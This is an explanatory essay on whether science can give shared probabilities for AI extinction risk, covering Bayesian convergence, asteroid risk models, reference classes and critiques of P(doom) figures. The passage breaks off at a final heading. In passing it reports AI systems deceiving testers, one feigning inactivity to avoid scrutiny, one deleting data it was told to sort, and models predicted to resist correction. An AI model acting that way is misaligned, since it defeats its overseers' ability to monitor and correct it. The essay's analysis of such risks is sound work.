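# Whether science can give shared probabilities for catastrophic AI risk

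## What a shared probability is and how a model can produce one

Extinction-level AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. People who study AI give personal estimates of this chance, informally called P(doom), that range from near 0% to near 100%. Estimates for some other hazards, such as asteroid impacts, are easier to agree on. Researchers can calculate roughly how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe should strike the Earth, and a doubter can go through the data and reasoning and reach much the same answer. Whether AI risk could have such an estimate depends partly on AI and partly on what it takes for people who start with very different estimates to reach the same one.

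P(doom) reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Axios, 2026; Fortune, 2026).

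Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and people interpreted the 10% very differently. Inside a lab, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with the risks of a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, where almost nobody would tolerate one chance in ten. But an airline's accident rate comes from flight records, while Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, as he indicated by introducing it with "I personally think".

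### Frequencies, credences and agreement

An accident rate is the frequency of accidents in a long run of similar cases. People with different opinions can calculate the same rate from the same records. No such record exists for human extinction, and none ever can, because no human would be left to make it.

Hubinger's figure is a credence, one person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Philosophers usually measure credences by bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a betting quotient as the amount the bettor loses if the claim is false, divided by the total stake. On this measure, someone with a credence of 10% should pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so for AI the bet is at most a thought experiment. A person whose credences break the rules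 of probability will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. That gives everyone a reason to keep their credences consistent, but it does very little to narrow the range of credences people can hold. One person can give a claim 1% and another can give it 50%, and both can be consistent.

In 1991 the philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a third kind of probability by extending the Dutch book from one person to a group. If the members of a group agree on a common betting quotient, that quotient is the group's intersubjective probability. Gillies argued that a group with a common interest has good reason to agree, because otherwise a bookmaker can take its money for certain. Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a husband has a credence of 25% in rain and his wife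 has 50%. A bookmaker offers each of them a bet that is fair at their own credence, and both accept. The husband pays $3 if it rains and receives $1 if it stays dry. The wife receives $2 if it rains and pays $2 if it stays dry. Together they lose $3 and gain $2 if it rains, and gain $1 and lose $2 if it stays dry, so the couple loses $1 either way.

Christensen drew the opposite conclusion. Spouses may obviously disagree about the weather, he thought, so a guaranteed loss of this sort cannot show that anyone is irrational. Easwaran and Stern answer that people have reason to align their credences when they share a goal and can coordinate, as two politicians of the same party can, but that rival fossil hunters who care only about their own success have no such reason. By that test, the staff of an agency that must write one rule for AI developers should settle on a common probability. The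 millions of strangers who read Coxon's post have much less reason to do so, even if nearly all of them want to survive. Kopec (2017), in *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, likewise repairs Gillies's argument but finds that the resulting rule applies to fewer groups than Gillies intended.

*Should we agree?* (Pettigrew 2022) sets out the argument that a group should agree on its credences because a bookmaker could otherwise guarantee it a loss. In a sequel, Pettigrew objects that a sure loss on one set of bets might be acceptable if the same credences did very well on others. He instead considers all the decisions the members might face and weights each by how likely they are to face it. Given some assumptions about those weights, any group that disagrees could adopt a set of shared credences that would give it a higher total expected payoff, however the world turns out.

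That is a better argument, but it still doesn't determine the number. A group that agrees on one in a million is as safe from the bookmaker as a group that agrees on 90%. Agreement can also come from imitation alone. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes discussed cases of uncertainty in 1937, in a passage that *Gillies on Probability and Uncertainty in Keynes' Economic Thinking* (2014) reproduces. He saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or of a new invention becoming obsolete: "We simply do not know." Investors still have to act, and one way they do so is to copy the majority, each assuming that the others are better informed. Gillies interprets the result as an intersubjective probability. Keynes thought its foundation so flimsy that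 it was liable to sudden and violent change.

A shared probability, in the sense that matters for AI risk, is one that informed people with different starting opinions come to hold because they accept the same method and evidence. Asteroid researchers have something like this. Agreement alone is not enough, so a laboratory's staff would not have a shared probability in this sense if they had all drifted towards 10% through casual conversation.

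### How evidence pulls opinions together

The standard account of how evidence changes a credence is Bayes's rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. On seeing a piece of evidence, a person multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

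new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one person gives a claim a probability of 1% and another gives it 50%. They then make five observations, each three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The observations are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, one result would not help us predict another. Five newspaper reports of one experiment would count as only one observation. Together, the observations multiply each person's odds by 3⁵, or 243. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of about 71%, and the other person's rise from 1:1 to 243:1, or about 99.6%.

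| Evidence | Person starting at 1% | Person starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Five observations, ratio 3 | about 71% | about 99.6% |
| Ten observations, ratio 3 | about 99.8% | above 99.99% |
| Five observations, ratio 1.1 | about 1.6% | about 62% |

Ten observations nearly eliminate a fifty-fold difference in starting opinion if the evidence is strong, but barely change it if the evidence is weak. The sceptic needs nine observations with a likelihood ratio of 3 to get past 99%, but 97 with a ratio of 1.1. So people can disagree for a long time without anybody being stubborn, if the available evidence is about as probable on one view as on the other.

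The table overstates how much the evidence brings the two people together. The second person's odds are 99 times the sceptic's at both the start and the end, and their credences converge only because both are close to 100%. If ten equally strong observations had counted against the claim, the credences would have ended at about 1 in 59,000 and 1 in 5.8 million. Both people would then think the claim very unlikely, but their probabilities would still differ about a hundredfold. That difference wouldn't matter for most purposes, but it might when the claim is about everyone dying.

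The arithmetic also assumes that both people assign the same likelihood ratio to each observation. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* gives an example in which they don't. Two polling experts consider an election with two parties and two candidates in each. One gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the other gives it 7/12. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers the probability to 1/3. The second thinks it has picked its stronger one and raises the probability to 2/3. The same news has moved them further apart, though neither has made a mistake. The paper shows that this happens exactly when one person's likelihood ratio for the evidence is below 1 and the other's is above it. So people need to agree beforehand on what an observation would mean.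 Providing that shared interpretation is one of the main uses of a causal model, which is an explicit account of which factors produce an outcome and how, from which one can calculate what to expect.

The observations in the table push both people towards certainty, but a useful risk figure is usually somewhere in between, such as one in a million a year. A model can let people share such a figure if they agree on a process that involves chance and then learn its rate from data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates the simplest case, a coin of unknown bias. One observer initially expects heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%, while the coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart, and both are close to 65%. They could come to share this probability because both accepted from the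 beginning that they were watching one coin with one fixed bias.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general result of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people see the same unending stream of observations, update by Bayes's rule, and agree on which events are possible. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) state the last condition this way in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. However much the two people disagree about how probable those events are, each should be certain that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the stream's whole future will shrink to zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, puts it more briefly, writing that rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data.

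Each of those conditions matters. Someone who gives a claim a probability of exactly zero will never revise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Two people can also agree that every finite run of flips is possible and still fail to converge. If one is certain that the coin lands heads half the time in the long run, and the other is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time, each will attribute conflicting results to luck and keep the same view, however many flips they see.

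The theorem also doesn't guarantee agreement by any particular time. After 600 flips in the coin simulation, the two observers nearly agreed about the next flip but still differed by 23 percentage points on some claim about the long run. (Strictly, it is a related theorem that guarantees convergence for a coin with one fixed bias.) The theorem also covers only what people can learn from a stream of data they both watch. For AI extinction, that data cannot be past extinctions. It would have to be other things, such as test results or accidents, and people would first have to accept that those bear on extinction in a known way.

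### Asteroid impacts

People can share a probability for an asteroid catastrophe even though nobody has witnessed one on that scale. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is sceptical of existential risk probabilities in general but treats asteroid risk as the exception. Researchers use thousands of observed small impacts to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They extend that relation to impacts far larger than any on record, and separately estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. The risk is the expected frequency of impacts at that energy.

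As an invented example, suppose impacts of at least 1 unit of energy happen ten times a year, those of at least 10 units once a year, and those of at least 100 units once every ten years. Each tenfold rise in energy makes impacts ten times rarer. If global catastrophe begins at 100 million units, which is six more tenfold rises, the same rule gives one such impact every ten million years.

The last six steps go beyond the data, and a critic may reasonably ask why the rule should hold there. But the critic can calculate how much an error in the rule would matter. If each step made impacts eight times rarer instead of ten, the catastrophic impact would come about every 2.6 million years, a roughly fourfold change. The critic can also check the rule against any new medium-sized impact. Two people who began with very different hunches would then disagree only about the rule's slope and the threshold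 for catastrophe, both of which can be measured or calculated from physics.

Asteroid risk is much easier to estimate because asteroids are purely physical objects. Small and large impacts come from the same kind of process, and publishing a forecast does not change an asteroid's course. The essay therefore warns that the method does not carry over to other existential risks. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. At a minimum, a comparable model of AI risk would need frequent events that, like small impacts, resemble the feared one closely enough to reveal its rate. It would also need a reason to believe that the relation still holds at the extreme.

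### What counts as extinction-level

The asteroid calculation also starts from a fairly clear definition of the event, which estimates of P(doom) often lack. Hubinger spoke of AI killing all humans, and his colleague Samuel Marks of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10–20% chance of extinction, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, "doom" means literal extinction to some people and includes wider kinds of collapse for others. It is therefore a mistake to compare these figures as if they were estimates of the same event. A broader event is always at least as probable as a narrower one inside it, so Amodei could give a higher figure than Hinton even if they agreed on the probability of every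 outcome.

Deadlines matter just as much. If the risk stayed constant at 10% a decade, it would add up to about 54% by 2100. If it all lay in one transition during the next ten years, the risk by 2100 would remain near 10%. Converting an estimate for one date into an estimate for another therefore requires some model of the risk over time, even a crude one.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) revises the definition of the event from human extinction to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The extinction must be premature because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. The definition covers more than humans because, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a disaster if humans evolved into something else or gave way to successors with similar intelligence and capacity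 for feeling. If machines replaced every human being, humans would be extinct, but if the machines were sentient, this might not count as a catastrophe under the revised definition. Somebody who expects sentient successors could therefore give a high probability to human extinction and a low one to the extinction of intelligent, sentient life.

The definition also leaves out cases that many people fear as much. Greaves lists a war or pandemic after which civilisation never recovers, a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to hold the world for good, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. To include them, she turns to value. An existential catastrophe is then an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where expected value is an average over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.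 In simplified notation, an event *C* qualifies if

$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E_X[V])$$

Here *V* is the value of the future, and the subscripts mean "supposing that *C* happens" and "supposing that *X* happens", where *X* is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The fraction α sets how bad an event must be to count. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Using 50% includes more events and so raises the total probability.

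Which events count as existential catastrophes depends on what "supposing" an event means. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. If supposing an event means updating on the news of it, the public's later discovery that the dictatorship is permanent would itself count as an existential catastrophe, because the discovery makes the future look much worse. Greaves prefers to ask what the event would cause, and on that reading the catastrophe is the takeover.

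The formula itself contains a probability, and Greaves considers two interpretations of it. It could be the probability that someone's evidence supports, or an objective chance given by a theory of how people and states behave. John F. Kennedy may have meant the second kind when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. A successful causal model of AI risk would be a theory that gives objective chances.

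This definition also contains a value judgement, so people who agree on every prediction may still disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Some ethical views deny that early extinction would be enormously bad, and anyone who holds one will need a different benchmark. A definition in terms of extinction or permanent loss of human control mostly avoids that problem, because it describes what happens without judging how bad it is. However, nobody living through such a loss of control could be sure that it was permanent. Nobody has yet found a unit for measuring loss of control either, whereas asteroid researchers can state their threshold in units of energy.

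## The view that no method can justify a number for AI extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think that nobody has a defensible probability for AI extinction and that governments should not rely on the figures people quote. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that a state must justify the restrictions it imposes, because a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the people who would have benefited can ask why. An official who cites a 10% risk must be able to explain that figure, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster.

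The law professor Matthew Tokson, in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), objects that this premise would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He has a point about the wording, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many laws on drugs, guns and land use. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could rest on a weaker premise, that a government should be able to show its reasoning to the people a rule burdens. But a government can reason about a danger without giving a probability, so the weaker premise only counts against rules that depend on one. It also applies to arguments against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, and a reader commented under the essay that they can hardly be confident of this if the risk is so difficult to estimate.

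### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability: by appealing to past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who make up the reference class. The insurer has to choose the class, perhaps drivers in the same city or of the same age, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to estimate this way. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so anyone forecasting a Greek exit had to use a broader class. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused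 mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the two main unknowns: whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that we can learn something from such cases, but not that we can derive a probability from them.

A theory can sometimes produce a probability without past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six known busts of Napoleon for a jewel, so the only uncertainty is which bust contains it. Asteroid researchers combine physical theory with data on small impacts to estimate the chance of large ones. For AI, the attempts that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss are estimates of the computing power that human-level AI would need. Several assume that it would need roughly as many computations as a human brain, and make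 further assumptions about the brain. Those assumptions are much shakier than the asteroid ones, and they have no bearing on whether people would lose control.

Public arguments about AI suggest that the missing theory is the main source of disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared about 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. On average, 40% of the root disagreements in a pair were about what causes what, and 26% were about what will happen. Only 19% were about present facts, although such facts made up nearly 39% of the premises. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive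 and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but they include some of the best-known people on each side.

A theory would also have to specify how people respond to the danger. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that researchers can calculate asteroid risk by assuming that nobody would try to deflect an asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity. Companies also try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. So two forecasters may give different figures only because one expects people to do more to prevent a catastrophe.

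Narayanan and Kapoor object that even a good model's final figure would contain a guess, because no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. That guess can affect the figure more than the model does. If a model puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is really 10%, the total risk is about one in a thousand. This is a serious problem for any very low estimate, but it applies to every model. Asteroid models can be checked against new impacts, which narrows the range of plausible guesses.

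### Judgement and track records

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement, and their figures for AI extinction differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect the figures to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules can also raise the figures. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million does best by reporting the average, about 5%, even though they think the risk may well be negligible.

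There are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor find these less persuasive and leave them out, arguing that the people who want restrictions are the ones who must justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for a policy debate, but we can't use it to judge whether the numbers are too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record on other subjects is no reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained number for AI extinction, because the subjects are too different. Similarly, an excellent record on elections would not persuade many people that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on statistical grounds that even if the subjects were similar, no realistic track record could show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

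### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Their argument uses a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is therefore the better forecaster. How many forecasts must each make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average score?

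Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it takes roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It takes about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared error of the forecast. They conclude that a habit of overestimating such risks is "empirically undetectable".

They reach the hundred million as follows. G's floor is ε, here 0.01. The forecasts differ only on a fraction ε of the events, and on those events F's expected advantage is also roughly ε, so its average advantage over all events is roughly ε². After *N* forecasts, the difference between the average scores has a random error of about √(0.1/*N*). For that error to be smaller than ε², *N* must be around 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million.

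This leaves out constants that turn out to matter. For an event with a true probability *p* below ε, F's expected advantage is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over all events, this is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. The variance of a single score is 0.25, not 0.1. In the thought experiment F and G forecast different events, so their luck is independent and the difference between their averages has a variance of 0.5/*N*. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, F's advantage must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of that difference:

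$$N \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.5}{0.000025^2} \approx 2.2 \text{ billion}$$

Using the unrounded advantage gives 2.1 billion. On its own terms, then, the essay understates its case about twentyfold.

But there is no need to give F and G different events. If they forecast the same ones, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and nearly all the luck cancels out. The difference between their scores on a single event then has a variance of only about 0.000025, which happens to be close to the average advantage itself:

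$$N \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.000025}{0.000025^2} \approx 108{,}000$$

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Different events, with constants | about 2.1 billion | about 1.9 trillion |
| Same events | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same events, counting only those below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

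The figures for the same events are slightly too low, because the formula assumes a symmetrical spread and F's rare losses are large. Correcting for this raises the 108,000 to about 140,000, of which around 1,400 have true probabilities below 1%.

So the bias is detectable. Forecasting tournaments already give everyone the same questions, and an organiser could test for G's bias by asking only about long shots. Asking about a thousand or so would be a lot of work but possible. G's bias is also fairly mild, since the events below 1% have an average probability of 0.5%. A larger bias, such as saying 1% when the truth is one in a million, is easier to detect. If 300 independent events that a forecaster put at 1% all fail to happen, the 1% looks doubtful, because if it were right, the chance of none happening would be less than 5%.

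Part of the statistical argument still holds. G's habit worsens G's score by only 0.000025 points per forecast, so if G is even slightly better than F at everyday questions, G will have the better overall score, and more questions of the same mix won't change that. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to anyone's judgement of small risks. Refuting 1% is also much easier than confirming one in a million. Ruling out even one in ten thousand at the same standard would take about 30,000 long shots, none of which happened.

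The bigger difficulty is that the unlikely events in a tournament would differ from AI extinction. F might beat G on coups, bank failures and freak storms, but a doubter could still ask why success with storms should carry over to AI. That question is the reference class problem. The statistical argument was meant to work even for someone who had set that problem aside, but it doesn't, so the case against track records mostly depends on it.

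### Whether the world can correct the number

*Not Even Wrong*, published by the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI and philosophy, is another attack on P(doom). It proposes testing any probability by asking whether observations could show it to be wrong. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have exposed the mistake. Early in the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists modelled the disease using data on hospital admissions and severe cases, and could then test the models against actual deaths.

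AI researchers also have measurements, which show that some models behave deceptively under laboratory conditions and that existing alignment techniques fail in specific ways. However, no causal model connects those findings to extinction. If a new AI system deceived its testers twice as often as the last one, nobody could calculate whether a P(doom) of 15% should rise to 16% or to 30%. This objection is more precise than the objection that AI extinction has no reference class, because it identifies what a causal model would have to supply.

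Cosmos Institute goes further and argues that no outcome could show that a P(doom) of 30% was wrong. The same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, but a weather forecaster makes thousands of similar forecasts, which we can check together. A single outcome can still be evidence. Suppose one person gives extinction by some date a 1% chance and another gives it 95%. Human survival past that date would be about 20 times as probable on the first person's view as on the second's. It would barely distinguish 1% from 10%, though, because survival is only 1.1 times as probable on the lower estimate. In either case, the evidence would arrive too late to help anyone decide what to do about the risk.

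Some people reply that P(doom) is only a degree of belief and so needs no reference class. Cosmos Institute answers with an argument from *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007). A one-off event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one we choose. AI extinction could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Someone forming a degree of belief has to decide how much weight to give each class, just as a statistician does.

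Hájek does accept that a purely subjective credence, limited only by consistency, can escape the reference class problem. But it is then unclear why anyone should be guided by it, and the problem returns once we require evidence to constrain credences. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that calling a patient's chances a credence doesn't tell the doctor which objective considerations ought to constrain it. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, find that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. That result can help a weather service, but not somebody estimating the chance of human extinction.

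The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made the complaint more bluntly in June 2023, in Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*. He asked those who fear extinction, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that they were getting into a danger zone. These are good questions, although Andreessen has money at stake. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME.

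Researchers can test parts of the argument. Cosmos Institute's examples include the predictions that particular kinds of training will produce deception and that models above some level of capability will resist correction. Experiments could refute either prediction. Nobody has a comparable test for the claim that AI will kill everyone or for the claim that it won't. Cosmos Institute reports Andreessen's own P(doom) as 0%, and if he means exactly zero, no test result could change his mind.

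### Precedents for each step

Tokson thinks Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss past cases too quickly. Extinction by AI has never happened, but he divides it into three steps, each with precedents. Somebody must develop AI more capable than people, the AI must fail to share human goals, and humanity must then die out as other displaced species have.

Tokson argues that such AI may be developed by pointing to fields where machines already outperform people, such as chess and Go, and to past breakthroughs in AI design. To show that its goals could be misaligned, he cites an AI system that was trained to sort data quickly and deleted all of it, and another that pretended to be inactive to avoid scrutiny. Corporations and human agents also often fail to serve the people they are supposed to serve. As evidence for the risk of extinction, he notes that other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000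 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems. The only remaining step is to multiply the three probabilities.

The precedents show that history is some guide. Somebody who had never heard of a machine pursuing the wrong goal should worry more after reading Tokson's examples. But getting a probability from them is much harder. We can't tell from a list of misaligned systems what share of superintelligent systems would be misaligned, or how badly. Likewise, an extinction rate 1,000 times the historical one can still leave most species alive if the historical rate was low enough.

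Multiplying the three probabilities then compounds the uncertainty. If reasonable people can put each one anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product can be anything from 0.1% to 73%. Each probability must also assume that the earlier parts have happened. For misalignment, this means estimating the chance that a superintelligent system would be misaligned, and the failures of much weaker systems are only indirect evidence of that.

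### Building the reference classes

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to turn such precedents into numbers. He collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across the board, and used them to estimate the chance that it causes human extinction by 2070. Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, the answer ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These figures are priors, or starting points for people to adjust in the light of other arguments. His estimates of the risk over fifty years came from five classes:

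| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Species that died out after a more capable one appeared | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Harm from AI systems to date | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | nearly 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |

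The average for species is more than a thousand times the average for known threats. Which average someone gives more weight depends on whether they see AGI as a rival species or as one more thing that people say could kill everyone. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to species, followed by known threats, but he describes his weights as partly intuitive and invites readers to change them.

The choices within a class matter almost as much. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff uses that 50% as one estimate. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows the others caused no extinctions, so he also includes an estimate of one eighth of 50%, or 6.25%. Humans are also one of about 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%. All three estimates are based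 on the same extinctions, and they differ because it is unclear which animals were "superintelligent" compared with the rest.

The class of past inventions poses a different problem because none of them caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a standard statistical assumption about the unknown rate, called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next one a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is 4.5% if we count ten such inventions and 0.5% if we count a hundred. Another common assumption, that every rate is equally likely at the start, would give 8.3% after ten. The record of inventions rules out very high rates, but otherwise the answer depends heavily on how we count and what we assume. Freitas-Groff acknowledges both points.

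Freitas-Groff gives the overall mean as roughly 0.03% to 4%, with both ends of the range calculated from the same classes. An ordinary weighted average gives 3.75%, mainly because of the few high estimates. A geometric average, which gives very low estimates more influence, gives 0.03%. The choice of average therefore changes the result about a hundredfold, even with no disagreement about the evidence. The calculations also contain at least one error, since the geometric average for harm from AI systems is higher than the highest estimate in that class. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and does not present it as final.

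Freitas-Groff anticipates the complaint that this is "reference-class tennis", in which each side just cites its favourite class. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person needs to reach a high or low figure. Most of the classes support neither odds of extinction above 50% nor a risk so tiny that only the enormous stakes could justify attention to it. Those results are useful, especially against people who are certain either way. But a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is far too wide to be a shared probability, and he obtained it using only the classes he thought worth including.

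These numbers also cover only extinction, not permanent loss of control. Freitas-Groff separately estimates that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans. In comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explains that this share is not the chance that people lose control, because people might still decide what the AI does with the resources. He expects the total existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between his extinction and takeover ranges.

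He adds in those comments that his own final probabilities are all higher than his reference classes suggest. He has a reason to go higher than the known threats, at least, because it is difficult to kill every human by accident, and an AI that pursued its own goals might do it on purpose. That could well be right, but it is a theory about how advanced AI would behave, and someone who rejects it has no reason to make the same adjustment.

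## The view that evidence cannot reconcile rival theories of AI risk

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that today's forecasters can justify a number. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that even reasoners with unlimited computing power and flawless logic, updating their credences by Bayes's rule, would keep different probabilities of AI catastrophe, because nothing they could observe before a catastrophe would show whose theory was right.

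The author calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The risk of a huge asteroid impact is canonical, even though nobody has seen one, because routine observations keep bringing everyone's estimates into the same narrow range. The author thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is only "partially identified", an idea the economist Charles Manski developed for data that can narrow a quantity to a range but no further.

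Suppose a pollster asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. A fifth refuse to answer, and half of the others say yes. If everyone who answered was honest, between 40% and 60% of the sample have cheated, depending on how many of those who refused have cheated. Polling a million more people would not narrow that range if a fifth of them refused as well. A pollster who wants a single figure has to assume something about the people who refused, and two pollsters with different assumptions will get different figures from the same answers. The author thinks anyone who states a precise P(doom) is relying on a similar kind of assumption.

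### Theories that predict the same present

The essay's running example is a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom has compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He reasons that everyone alive today will die anyway, so a large risk might be worth taking. Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which AI is an approaching asteroid and people who reason like Bostrom resemble a cult. The pairing is awkward because Bostrom doesn't defend a low P(doom). As the author notes, Bostrom works out what to do at values from 1% to 99%. The essay's argument is easier to follow as a contest between a misalignment theory, on which advanced AI will probably pursue the wrong goals and destroy us, and an institutional theory, on which companies and governments will probably keep it safe.

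The author thinks both theories can fit everything that has happened so far. Another year without a catastrophe is about as probable under one theory as under the other, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and everyone's odds barely change. The author writes that even a thousand years of safe AI would not bring the two sides to agreement.

The view that evidence cannot reconcile rival theories can't be right for most versions of the misalignment theory. If the theory implies a risk of 1% a year, ten safe years have a probability of about 90% and hardly count against it. But a thousand safe years would have a probability of about 1 in 23,000, and its supporters would have to abandon it or say that the danger begins later. The view is much stronger over ten years than over a thousand, and ten years may be all the time governments have to decide.

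### Why the starting odds matter

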